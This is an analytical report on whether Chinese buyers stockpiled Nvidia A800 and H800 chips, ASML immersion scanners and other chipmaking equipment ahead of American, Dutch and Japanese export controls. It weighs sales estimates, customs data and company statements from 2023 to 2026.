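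Nobody has published a count of A800 and H800 shipments. Epoch AI estimated sales largely from Nvidia's revenue, assuming that the two models made up about 20% of sales through late 2023, in line with China's share of Nvidia's data-centre business. This method gives a reasonable total but cannot show whether deliveries sped up as the ban approached, because it doesn't account for monthly changes in China's share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 29,000 A800s and 7,000 H800s in the first quarter of 2023. By these estimates, more than 90% of H800s arrived after March, but Nvidia introduced the chip only that spring, so this would have happened without any threat of a ban.

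Another research firm, Omdia, estimated that Tencent bought 50,000 H800s in 2023, Baidu 30,000 and Alibaba 25,000, according to Longport's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?*. Palazzolo reported in *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* that industry experts thought Omdia's figures looked "directionally accurate". But they are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's total, because these three buyers' 105,000 chips would leave only about 11,000 for ByteDance, DeepSeek and everyone else. ByteDance alone had reportedly ordered large numbers of H800s, so either Omdia's figures are too high or Epoch AI's are too low.

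Tencent provides the best evidence of a real reserve. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November 2023 that the company had been the first to order the H800 and had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China. According to Bloomberg, he said this was enough to develop Tencent's own AI model, Hunyuan, for at least another couple of generations. Lau did not say when Tencent had bought the chips, according to Toh's *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*. If Tencent was the first to order, it may have bought much of its stock before the June reports of a new restriction.

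Lau's "generations" are also an unusual way to measure how long a stockpile will last, because the same H800s could train Hunyuan's next version and the one after that, though they would fall further behind newer chips each time. Lau was speaking to investors who were worried about the ban, so he had good reason to sound confident. He added that Tencent was looking for Chinese suppliers of training chips, which suggests that the inventory would not solve the problem for long.

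DeepSeek's work shows how much a company could do with a small part of these purchases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published 14 months after the cut-off, gives the number of H800s used to train the V3 model as 2,048, less than 2% of the total that Epoch AI estimates reached China.

DeepSeek had to design the training around the slow connections. A common method, tensor parallelism, splits the calculations within each layer of a model among several chips, which must then exchange results at every layer. DeepSeek avoided it in training because it worked poorly at 400 gigabytes per second. Instead, DeepSeek assigned different layers to different chips and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was still moving between them. It also fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network cards to speed up traffic between servers. Nvidia's reduction of the H800's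 connection speed forced DeepSeek to do more engineering but did not stop it from training a large model.

In 2025 DeepSeek was still using H800 clusters to run V3 and its reasoning model R1 for users, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). It used groups of 32 chips to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate the answers. Nvidia had lost the right to sell H800s to China more than a year earlier.

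## ASML scanners before the Dutch licence rules, 2023 to 2024

A chipmaker buying an ASML scanner has to plan much further ahead than an internet company buying Nvidia chips. In 2023 ASML took about 18 months to deliver a machine after an order, according to Jan-Peter Kleinhans of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, cited in TechNode (2023). The Dutch government took seven months to turn its January 2023 understanding with Washington and Tokyo into a binding rule, so a Chinese firm that ordered a scanner on the first news of that understanding could not have counted on receiving it in time. Yet China's imports of Dutch scanners rose steeply in 2023 and stayed high for most of 2024.

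### From an understanding to a licence

None of the three governments published the terms of the understanding. On 28 January ASML (2023) told investors that the understanding would cover advanced lithography tools and other equipment, and that writing it into law would take time. Kitco (2023) reported that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, wrote in February that new restrictions would take months to draw up and enact. Chinese customers could therefore learn from ASML that they had months before the restrictions took effect.

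On 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told the lower house of parliament in a letter (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023) that she planned to require licences for the most advanced immersion DUV scanners and to publish the rule before the summer. The letter named no models. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published the same day, ASML interpreted "most advanced" as the NXT:2000i and later models, although it had not received an exact definition. It added that less advanced immersion scanners served makers of mature chips well. Buyers therefore had a good idea of which models would need a licence almost six months before the rule took effect.

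The Dutch government published the rule on 30 June 2023. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) identifies the scanners that need a licence by two measurements. One is the smallest feature the machine can print in a single exposure, which must be 45 nanometres or less. Immersion scanners meet this test because they can print features of about 36 nanometres. Dry scanners have air instead of water under the lens, so their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. With the same light, they reach 48 nanometres at best and need no licence.

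The other measurement is overlay, the error a scanner makes when it lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. A small overlay matters most in multi-patterning. The rule covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which were the NXT:2000i and later models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023).

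The licence requirement began on 1 September, two months after publication. Schreinemacher said the notice would give companies "the time they need to adapt", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). ASML could apply for licences before that date, and it obtained some that let it keep shipping to China until the end of 2023. The effective deadline for Chinese buyers of the most advanced scanners was therefore 31 December. ASML had warned them not to expect deliveries in 2024, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. A later trade minister told parliament that the government had granted "a few" licences for China by February 2024, each of which could cover several shipments, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk*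 (2024).

ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January, disclosed that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for 2023 shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. These scanners cost €80 million to €90 million each, and Bloomberg attributed the withdrawal to American pressure, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). The minister declined to tell parliament whether Washington had asked for it. ASML's permission to ship was about to end anyway, so the withdrawal can only have stopped the final few deliveries. ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

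### The less advanced scanners

The Dutch rule left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, although chipmakers can use them to print 7-nanometre chips. BIS brought both models under American licensing with its October 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment. A foreign-made machine normally falls under American export rules only if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*, BIS removed that minimum for certain DUV scanners, so a small American component was enough to bring them under the rules.

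BIS required a licence only for shipments to factories that made advanced chips. Wennink told analysts that this meant "a handful" of Chinese factories, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). The House Select Committee on the CCP gives SMIC South, which has 7-nanometre production lines, as an example. Other Chinese factories could still buy the NXT:1980i without a licence.

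The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024 by extending its own rule to immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. This time it gave one day's notice. According to Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), the notice was short because the ministry had already involved the industry and wanted to spare it substantial disadvantages.

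ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called the updated requirement a technical change, because the company would now apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch requirement is formally broader than the American one, since it covers every customer outside the European Union. But the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said that officials would decide case by case and that the measure was not an export ban.

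| From | ASML models | Customers covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | NXT:2000i and later | All outside the EU | Dutch licence needed; ASML had licences for China until the end of the year |
| 17 November 2023 | NXT:1970i and 1980i | A handful of advanced Chinese factories | American licence needed |
| 1 January 2024 | NXT:2000i and later | China | ASML no longer expected to deliver |
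| 7 September 2024 | NXT:1970i and 1980i | All outside the EU | Dutch licence needed instead of an American one |

The buying window for the most advanced immersion scanners lasted about eleven months, from late January to the end of December 2023. For most Chinese factories, the window for the NXT:1980i lasted until at least September 2024, and sales could continue under licence after that.

### What the customs data show

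China imported Dutch lithography machines worth $2.58 billion between January and July 2023, 64.8% more than a year earlier, according to an analysis by the Chinese consultancy JW Insights reported in Shen's *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* (2023). Nearly all of them came from ASML, which had forecast in January that its sales to China would hold steady at about €2.2 billion ($2.36 billion) for the whole year. Shen gives this as 14% of ASML's total revenue, but that would put total revenue at about €15.7 billion, which is far too low and close to what ASML earned from machines alone in 2022.

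Much of the increase came in July 2023, the first month after the Dutch government published its rule. Imports that month were worth $626 million, nearly eight times as much as in July 2022. In the first half of the year, they had grown by only about a third.

In November 2023 China imported 16 Dutch machines worth $762.7 million, 1,050% more than a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post. The increase is so large mainly because imports in November 2022 were very low; they must have been worth only about $66 million, less than the price of a single NXT:2050i. Earlier months of 2023 are a better comparison. Imports averaged about $720 million a month in October and November, roughly twice the average for January to July.

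The average price of the machines rose from $32 million in October to almost $48 million in November, which suggests that the later shipments included more of the advanced scanners whose licences were about to end. In the South China Morning Post's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, described the imports as a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

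### China's share of ASML's sales

Every quarter, ASML reports China's share of its system sales, meaning sales of machines. Its total sales also include servicing and upgrades. Press reports often confuse the two. For example, BNN Bloomberg's *ASML CEO sees slow chip recovery extending well into 2025* (2024) put ASML's Chinese sales in the third quarter of 2024 at €2.79 billion, "nearly half of ASML's total". That was 47% of system sales but 37% of total sales.

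| Quarter | China's share of ASML's system sales | Steps taken in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 8% | Understanding with Washington and Tokyo; Dutch letter to parliament |
| Q2 2023 | 24% | Dutch rule published on the last day |
| Q3 2023 | 46% | Dutch rule in force |
| Q4 2023 | 39% | American rule in force; ASML's licences end |
| Q1 2024 | 49% | None |
| Q2 2024 | About 48% (estimate) | None |
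| Q3 2024 | 47% | NXT:1970i and 1980i move to Dutch licensing |
| Q4 2024 | 27% | New American equipment rules |

The shares for the first three quarters of 2023 come from TrendForce, and the next two come from TMTPost's *ASML Expects Strong Sales in China for 2024 Despite Tech Curbs* (2024). Both describe them only as shares of sales, but the four figures for 2023 average 29%, which matches China's share of system sales for the full year in ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025). That presentation also gives the shares for the last two quarters of 2024. The estimate for the second quarter of 2024 comes from subtracting the other three quarters from China's annual total.

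In 2024, China bought €8.9 billion worth of ASML systems, 40% more than in 2023, according to Counterpoint Research's *ASML's 2024 Revenue Hits Record High, Logic Segment to Lead in 2025*. This was 41% of ASML's system sales. Sterling (2025) reported in *ASML says in annual report export curb worries hit customer spending* that China's share of total sales was 36%.

The 2023 Dutch deadline does not easily explain the 2024 figures. China's share peaked in the first quarter of 2024, after ASML had stopped shipping its most advanced immersion scanners there, so Chinese firms must have been buying many older models.

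### Ninety immersion scanners in 2024

ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that 70% of them, or about 90 scanners worth roughly $5 billion to $7 billion, went to China.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from ASML, also puts China's share of immersion scanners at 70% in 2024, up from 26% in 2022 and 45% in 2023. The two estimates for 2024 may not be independent, because Fedasiuk and Torres could have taken their percentage from the committee.

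ASML's published unit counts allow a better check of the committee's figures. The company sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, made up of 129 immersion scanners, 44 EUV scanners and 245 dry machines. The committee says that China bought 70% of the immersion scanners and 64% of the dry machines, which comes to 90 and 157. Together these are 59% of the total, the same overall share that the committee reports. The same calculation for 2023 gives 197 of 449 machines, or 44%, which also matches. All of these numbers ultimately come from ASML, but the company had little reason to exaggerate its Chinese sales to a committee that wanted to restrict them.

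The committee's data suggest that China received roughly 20 to 25 advanced scanners, worth around €2 billion, in 2023, before the cut-off. China bought about 56 immersion scanners that year. The committee says that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the more advanced NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero. If "orders" means machines delivered, and if nearly all 90 scanners in 2024 were NXT:1980i, then 30 to 35 of the 2023 scanners were also NXT:1980i, and the rest would have been more advanced models.

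Chinese chipmakers got at most a few dozen of ASML's best immersion scanners in 2023, and many more of the next model down over 2023 and 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that the 90 scanners from 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. At 100 passes per wafer, the upper limit is about 2.2 million a year, and only if the scanners run without stopping and print nothing else. ASML said in 2023 that it was shipping scanners to China for mature and mid-range chips, so many of them probably print those chips.

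### Orders from 2022

Chinese firms are unlikely to have ordered the machines imported in November in response to the Dutch rule, because the lead time is so long. TechNode nevertheless described the imports as an effort to stock up before the Dutch restrictions took full effect. Kleinhans estimated that firms would have ordered a scanner delivered in the last quarter of 2023 in the second or third quarter of 2022. That was before the January 2023 understanding, and mostly or entirely before the American equipment controls of October 2022. TechNode also reports Kleinhans as saying that the Dutch government had approved most of the November shipments by early 2023. This appears to be a mistake, since such machines needed no Dutch licence until September, but it does not affect the point about lead times.

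ASML gave a similar account when it reported its results in October 2023. Wennink said that customers had placed most of the orders for that year's Chinese shipments in 2022. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that some of the orders for the third-quarter shipments were even older, according to Alpha Spread's *ASML Holding NV*. Over the previous two years ASML had filled "significantly less than 50%" of Chinese demand, because customers worldwide wanted more machines than it could make. When customers elsewhere postponed their deliveries in 2023, ASML sent its spare machines to China.

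ASML has a commercial interest in presenting its Chinese sales as routine, since evidence of a rush would strengthen the case for tighter controls. But its account is consistent with its sales figures. ASML sold Chinese firms systems worth about €2.2 billion in 2022, €6.4 billion in 2023 and €8.9 billion in 2024. If it also sold them €2.2 billion in 2021, the four-year total is €19.7 billion, or about €4.9 billion a year. If Chinese firms wanted that same amount every year, ASML met 45% of their demand in 2021 and 2022, which is roughly in line with what Wennink said. Constant demand and a change in supply could therefore explain the whole surge, without any extra orders in 2023.

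ASML's order figures for the third quarter of 2023 also show no sign of a flood of new Chinese orders in the months when imports surged. ASML took net orders worth €2.1 billion from all its customers worldwide for machines other than EUV scanners, which Chinese firms cannot buy. New Chinese orders, after cancellations, are therefore unlikely to have exceeded that amount by much, yet ASML delivered machines worth about €2.4 billion to China in the same quarter.

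### What could still be stockpiling

The backlog shows that Chinese firms did not order most of these machines in response to the Dutch rule, but it does not explain why they had ordered more than twice as many as ASML could deliver. By 2022 they had good reason to expect more restrictions, because ASML had been unable to sell EUV scanners to China since 2019 and SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020. Some may have ordered immersion scanners for that reason, long before anyone announced a control on them.

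Chinese buyers may also have inflated their orders because machines were scarce and they expected to receive only part of what they asked for. This seems less likely, because Wennink said that customers had prepaid for the Chinese orders ASML was filling. Ordinary expansion is at least as plausible a motive as fear of export controls, since China was building many new factories at the time, but how much each contributed can't be determined from ASML's public figures.

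Lead times are also less conclusive for 2024 than for 2023. With a lead time of 18 months, a machine ordered just after the American controls of October 2022 would have reached China in the spring of 2024, and one ordered just after the January 2023 understanding would have arrived that summer. ASML's sales to China in 2024 were highest in the third quarter, at €2.8 billion. Chinese firms could therefore have ordered some of the machines sold that quarter because they saw the Dutch controls coming. These would mostly have been NXT:1980i scanners and dry machines, which the Dutch government was not yet proposing to restrict, so the buyers would have been guarding against later rules.

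This is only a possibility. Lead times may have shortened once other customers began to postpone deliveries, and in October 2024 ASML still attributed China's high share to demand it had previously been unable to meet and to weaker demand elsewhere, according to China Daily (2024). If the House committee is right that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled, and if it means new orders and not deliveries, the backlog cannot fully explain China's high share in 2024.

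The deadline may also have affected the timing of deliveries. ASML already had the 2022 orders on its books when it forecast in January 2023 that Chinese sales would stay level, so those orders alone cannot explain why sales nearly tripled that year. ASML must have filled them faster than it had expected. The jump in imports in July and the higher prices in November are both consistent with an effort to ship the advanced scanners first, while ASML was still allowed to. ASML and its customers had a strong incentive to do this, but ASML attributed the faster deliveries to other customers' delays, not to the deadline.

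The unit counts support ASML on this point, at least for 2024. China's purchases of immersion scanners rose from 56 in 2023 to 90 in 2024, while everyone else's fell from 69 to 39. ASML's total output of these machines hardly changed, so China's increase of 34 nearly matched the other buyers' decrease of 30.

Chinese firms still had to choose to take the scanners they had ordered. The chip industry was in a slump, and factories elsewhere were running below capacity and postponing deliveries. Chinese firms faced much the same market for chips but accepted all the scanners they could get, probably partly because of state subsidies and partly because they knew that a scanner refused in 2023 might not be for sale in 2025. A firm with that worry can stockpile without placing new orders, by accepting deliveries it might otherwise have postponed.

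In October 2023 Wennink did not expect deliveries to China to continue on that scale into 2024. They grew instead, and did not fall until the last quarter of 2024, when they made up 27% of system sales. ASML expected China to account for about 20% of total sales in 2025. Counterpoint Research attributed the expected decline mostly to the end of the backlog and partly to export controls. The decline is also consistent with stockpiling, because firms that had stockpiled scanners would have cut their purchases at that point.

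## Record equipment imports, and how much was stockpiling

In 2023 China imported almost $40 billion of chipmaking machines, including scanners. This was 14% more than in 2022, even though China's total imports fell by 5.5%. It was also the second-highest annual total since 2015, according to Bloomberg's *China buys near-record US$40 bil of chip gear to beat US curbs*, which calculated the figure from official customs data.

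SEMI, the trade association of the chip industry's suppliers, measures billings, which are what toolmakers charge for new equipment. By this measure, Chinese spending grew much faster and reached a record in 2024. The table uses data from SEMI (2024), SEMI (2025) and SEMI (2026). China's 2022 total is calculated backward from the growth rate.

| Year | China, $ billion | All other regions, $ billion | China's share |
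|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28.4 | 79.2 | 26% |
| 2023 | 36.6 | 69.7 | 34% |
| 2024 | 49.6 | 67.6 | 42% |
| 2025 | 49.3 | 85.8 | 37% |

The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained a third total from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Their revenue from China was $38 billion in their 2024 financial years, or 39% of their combined revenue. The $38 billion was 66% more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year.

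These totals differ because they count different things. Customs data cover imported machines, including tools for making blank wafers and flat-panel displays, but leave out anything built in China. SEMI compiles sales reported by its members and its Japanese counterpart's members, so its total may include some Chinese-made machines. The committee's figure covers only five companies, which have an estimated 80% to 85% of the world market, but it includes maintenance and other services. It also uses the companies' financial years, and Lam's 2024 financial year ended in June 2024.

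All three totals include equipment for foreign companies' factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. They do not distinguish machines in use from machines still in their crates.

### Rules that buyers could see coming

Japan announced on 31 March 2023 that it would require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The rule took effect on 23 July, so Chinese buyers had almost four months to act after the announcement, and about six after Japan's January understanding with the United States and the Netherlands. That was too little time to order and receive a scanner, but it may have been enough for some simpler tools or for a buyer who already had a place in the queue.

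The US rule of 2 December 2024 added 24 kinds of equipment to the control list and 140 organisations to the Entity List, and restricted high-bandwidth memory. Some of the listed companies had a more specific warning than the press reports of late July. In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to the Commerce Department that Huawei's hidden network of chip factories appeared to include Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn, all of which BIS added to the Entity List in December.

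The US government had said since 2022 that it would update its export controls every year, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, so Chinese chipmakers could expect further rules even without leaks. A company could therefore have a reason to buy early at almost any time. This makes stockpiling harder to detect, because there may be no period of normal buying to use as a comparison.

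### Sales to companies not yet listed

A Chinese group that expects the US government to list one of its factories can also buy tools through another company. The House Select Committee on the CCP found signs of this in the accounts of Lam, which makes etching and deposition tools. Companies already under American restrictions when they bought accounted for 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in its 2023 financial year and 7% in 2024. But over the same period, the share from all companies restricted by February 2025, including those restricted only after they bought, rose from 39% to 59%.

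The difference between the two shares is Lam's sales to companies that the government had not yet restricted but soon would. These sales rose from 10% of its revenue from China to 52%, or from about $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. Tokyo Electron's accounts show a smaller rise, from about 23% to 30%. The committee suggests that Lam may have moved sales from restricted customers to other customers that could still buy freely, but does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

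This evidence is suggestive, but the committee's definition of "restricted" weakens it. The definition includes companies on any of three government lists, of which only the Entity List limits exports. The memory maker CXMT counts as restricted because the Pentagon added it to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, but the committee says CXMT was not on the Entity List. Some of the $3.3 billion may therefore reflect an ordinary expansion by CXMT. Lam's 2024 financial year also ended about a month before the July press reports, so its customers' purchases that year could not have been a reaction to them.

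*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023, after spending almost nothing in 2022. That would be about 15% of SEMI's total for China. Many of the network's companies were not on the Entity List at the time. They were buying for new factories, so even equipment bought to get ahead of a listing did not necessarily go into storage.

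### What each explanation predicts

Chinese chipmakers could have bought record amounts of equipment without stockpiling any of it. The state was subsidizing factories that make older kinds of chips, Chinese memory makers were expanding, and toolmakers had machines to sell because customers elsewhere were buying less.

| Explanation | When purchases rise | Which tools | After delivery | Later purchases |
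|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Between a warning and the effective date | Those likely to be restricted, and spare parts | Some stay in storage | Fall, even for tools that remain legal |
| Subsidised factories for older chips | When money arrives and buildings are ready | Complete sets for older processes | Start production within months | Stay high until the building programme ends |
| Weak demand elsewhere | When other regions buy less | Those that other customers postponed | Start production | Fall when other regions recover |
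| Memory expansion | When memory is scarce | Many etching and deposition tools | Start production | Rise for as long as memory makers expand |

Imports of a restricted tool fall once export controls take effect, whether or not anyone stockpiled it, because sellers can no longer ship it. A fall in purchases of tools that are still legal is better evidence of earlier stockpiling.

### Research on trade under threat

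The economist Sylvanus Afesorgbor studied how buyers and sellers respond to threatened sanctions in *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on International Trade* (2019). He used a database of sanctions that governments had threatened or imposed since 1945, together with figures for trade between pairs of countries. His method was a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other characteristics. In simplified form, he estimated

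log(trade) = *b* × threat + *c* × sanction + other factors,

where "threat" and "sanction" are 1 if the measure was in place between the two countries and 0 if it was not. He found that *b* was positive and *c* negative, so trade rose under a threat and fell once the sanction began. Afesorgbor's explanation was that companies stockpile goods before they lose access to them.

The result makes stockpiling of chip equipment more plausible, but it doesn't show how much there was. It is an average over many disputes and all kinds of goods, and buyers can get most of those goods far more quickly than a chipmaking machine. The threats in the database also predate the modern chip controls. Governments don't issue threats at random either, and if they tend to threaten countries with which trade is already growing, some of the rise would have happened anyway.

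*Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (2019), by George Alessandria, Shafaat Khan and Armen Khederlarian, comes closer to testing for stockpiling because it uses the timing of imports within each year. In the 1990s the US Congress could vote every summer to end China's normal tariff treatment. The higher tariffs never came, but importers stocked up in case they did. American imports from China rose before each decision and fell back after each renewal, especially for goods that would have faced a large tariff increase.

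A similar study of chip equipment would compare monthly imports of tools that were about to be restricted with imports of similar tools that were not. This is difficult because Chinese customs codes group machines by function, such as etching or deposition, while the export rules often restrict only some machines in a group, based on their performance.

### The months before a rule

Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment were worth $4.3 billion in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier. Cao, in *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*, attributed the rise to stockpiling ahead of the American rule that took effect in November. But BIS announced the rule only in mid-October, too late to explain most of that month's deliveries. The first broad American equipment controls also probably held back shipments in October 2022, which would make the increase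 look larger.

SEMI's quarterly figures show no obvious rush before the December 2024 rule. Chinese billings were about $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2024, or 46% of the world total of $26.8 billion, according to Asia Economy's *Q2 Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Up 4% YoY*. They were about $12.9 billion in the third quarter, when the press first reported the coming restrictions. (The table in Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings increased 11% YoY in 3Q25* (2025) gives $12.29 billion for that quarter, but the 13% growth it lists for the next year implies the higher figure.) The other two quarters averaged $12.2 billion. Chinese chipmakers spent heavily all year, and a rush for a few kinds of tool might not show up in such large totals.

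The fall in billings to $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025 may have had little to do with stockpiling. It came just after the rule took effect, which would fit with buyers having brought purchases forward. But billings fell by a similar amount at the start of 2026, from $13.1 billion to $11.0 billion, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment association, and no comparable American rule had taken effect in the preceding quarter.

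### Machines that other customers did not want

Weak demand elsewhere fits the 2023 figures well. Chinese spending rose by $8.2 billion, while spending in all other regions combined fell by $9.5 billion. Taiwan's purchases dropped by 27% and South Korea's by 7%. Ajit Manocha, SEMI's chief executive, attributed the third-quarter decline in world billings to softening chip demand but said China was still buying strongly for older processes, according to Circuits Assembly's *Q3 semiconductor equipment billings drop 11%*.

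Spare machines explain Chinese purchases less well after 2023. In 2024 Chinese spending rose by another $13 billion, while the rest of the world cut its purchases by only $2.1 billion. In 2025 other regions spent $18 billion more, led by a 90% increase in Taiwan, and Chinese spending stayed almost the same. If Chinese chipmakers had mainly been buying machines that nobody else wanted, their purchases should have fallen when the other customers came back, although toolmakers can raise their output to supply both groups. Still, the spare machines better explain how Chinese firms could get so much equipment in 2023 than why they kept buying.

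### New factories and idle tools

State-backed construction explains sustained high spending better than stockpiling does. SEMI attributed the 2024 record to rapid expansion of Chinese factories and government support for domestic chip production. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, state-owned companies provided 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue that year, and their share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. The committee estimates that the three rounds of China's main chip fund total about $100 billion.

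But subsidies do not rule out stockpiling. An idle machine ties up money and loses value, and a state-owned company can bear that cost more easily than a private one whose shareholders want quick returns.

CSIS considers early buying the most likely reason toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere. Its best evidence is what toolmakers' executives said. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch equipment company, said Chinese purchases would probably decline because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. In August a Lam executive spoke of "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. CSIS concludes that many tools had probably not yet been installed.

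These remarks deserve some weight, because toolmakers know their customers' factories and had little to gain in Washington from describing sales as stockpiling. But "digest" can also refer to machines that a factory has installed and is still bringing up to full production, and nobody has published a count of uninstalled machines.

The sales trend itself is weaker evidence of stockpiling. According to CSIS's figures, the three big American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Fear of modern chip controls can't explain the early years, because the faster growth began about two years before the April 2018 restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which CSIS treats as the start of those controls.

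Chinese firms mostly bought tools for older chips, but that doesn't show how much they were stockpiling, because many of the same machines can make advanced chips. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. The first was on the Entity List for its advanced chips, while the second could import tools for older processes. SMIC could use a machine in the second building every day and still have it as a backup if the first lost its supplies.

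### Purchases after 2024

Chinese chipmakers' spending on equipment fell by only 0.5% in 2025. It should have fallen further if they had been working through a large stockpile, and toolmakers' executives had predicted such a drop. SEMI said the chipmakers were still investing in older processes and some advanced capacity. The spending figures came out after CSIS published its analysis, and they count against its view that early buying was the main cause of the record imports.

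Direct shipments of chipmaking equipment from the United States to China fell in 2025, as predicted, by 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. Servicing explains part of the gap, but much of it comes from the factories that all three companies have built in Southeast Asia. Chinese customs recorded $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore, up more than 17%, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than twice as much as in 2024. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that both were records.

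Combined imports from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia rose by at least 15% or so in 2025, from at most $9.6 billion to about $11.1 billion, even as direct American shipments collapsed.

The move to Southeast Asia began long before 2025. CSIS calculated that the ratio of American toolmakers' equipment sales in China to exports of such equipment from the United States was 1.1 in 2016, 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that companies had originally made much of this shift as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States.

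Shipments from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025 even though the December 2024 rule covered many tools made there, so most of the increase was presumably in tools that buyers could still legally get. Chinese firms may have bought some of them in case the next rule restricted them, but the increase doesn't look like the pause in buying that follows stockpiling.

The American companies became less dependent on China. Its share of Applied's revenue fell from 37% to 30%, of Lam's from 42% to 34% and of KLA's from 43% to 33%. Lam's decline was mostly due to growing sales elsewhere, as its Chinese revenue was $6.2 billion, compared with the committee's figure of about $6.3 billion a year earlier. Applied's finance chief said that American restrictions had closed off about 10% of the Chinese market to the company in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Some of Applied's decline was therefore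 a direct effect of the controls, and that part is not evidence of whether customers had stockpiled equipment.

### Memory makers

Memory expansion explains recent purchases better than the start of the surge. Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, said in 2024 that the company's largest Chinese customer, a maker of NAND storage chips, "went away in '23" because of the American controls. The growth in 2023 and 2024 came from other customers, according to remarks quoted by Patel and colleagues. Those customers could have included makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers, such as CXMT, but Chinese NAND makers cannot have been a main cause of the surge at Lam.

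By late 2026 memory makers had become the main buyers for several Chinese toolmakers. Analysts from the Japanese bank Nomura visited six of them in November and reported that new orders in 2026 had generally grown by at least 50%, according to World Journal's *中國半導體設備廠訂單爆滿 明後年早被預訂*. Naura, which has the broadest range of products, expected orders of about CNY 40 billion, up 67%. Memory accounted for about 40% of these, advanced logic for another 40% and older processes for 20%. Orders at Piotech, which makes deposition tools, had more than doubled, and about 60% came from memory makers. Nomura judged that customers had already booked most of the equipment that Chinese factories would need in 2027 and 2028.

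These orders are a useful comparison because foreign governments can't stop Naura from selling to Chinese factories, although they could cut off its imported parts. Chipmakers therefore have much less reason to stockpile Naura's machines than Lam's, so rapid growth in Naura's orders suggests that they plan to use the machines for production. However, some of that growth comes from replacing foreign tools, and customers may be ordering years ahead because they expect a shortage.

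The boom is also worldwide. Global equipment billings reached $48.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, and SEMI (2026) described the growth as broad-based across regions. A rise in Chinese purchases in 2026 therefore can't be attributed to the MATCH Act without first accounting for this global growth.

### How large a reserve the figures allow

Chinese billings in the first half of 2025 were $21.6 billion, $3.2 billion less than in an average half of 2024. If the whole shortfall came from purchases that chipmakers had brought forward, those purchases made up about 6% of their 2024 spending. The share would be higher if their spending would otherwise have grown in 2025. But billings in the second half were $27.7 billion, which nearly made up the difference, so some of the shortfall may have been late deliveries.

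This calculation can detect only a reserve that chipmakers used up in place of new purchases. If they kept spare machines in storage and went on buying, or replaced old reserves with new ones each year, their annual spending would look the same as that of an industry with no reserve. Chipmakers had some reason to keep buying in 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Finding a lasting reserve would require records of which machines each factory has installed and how much they are used.

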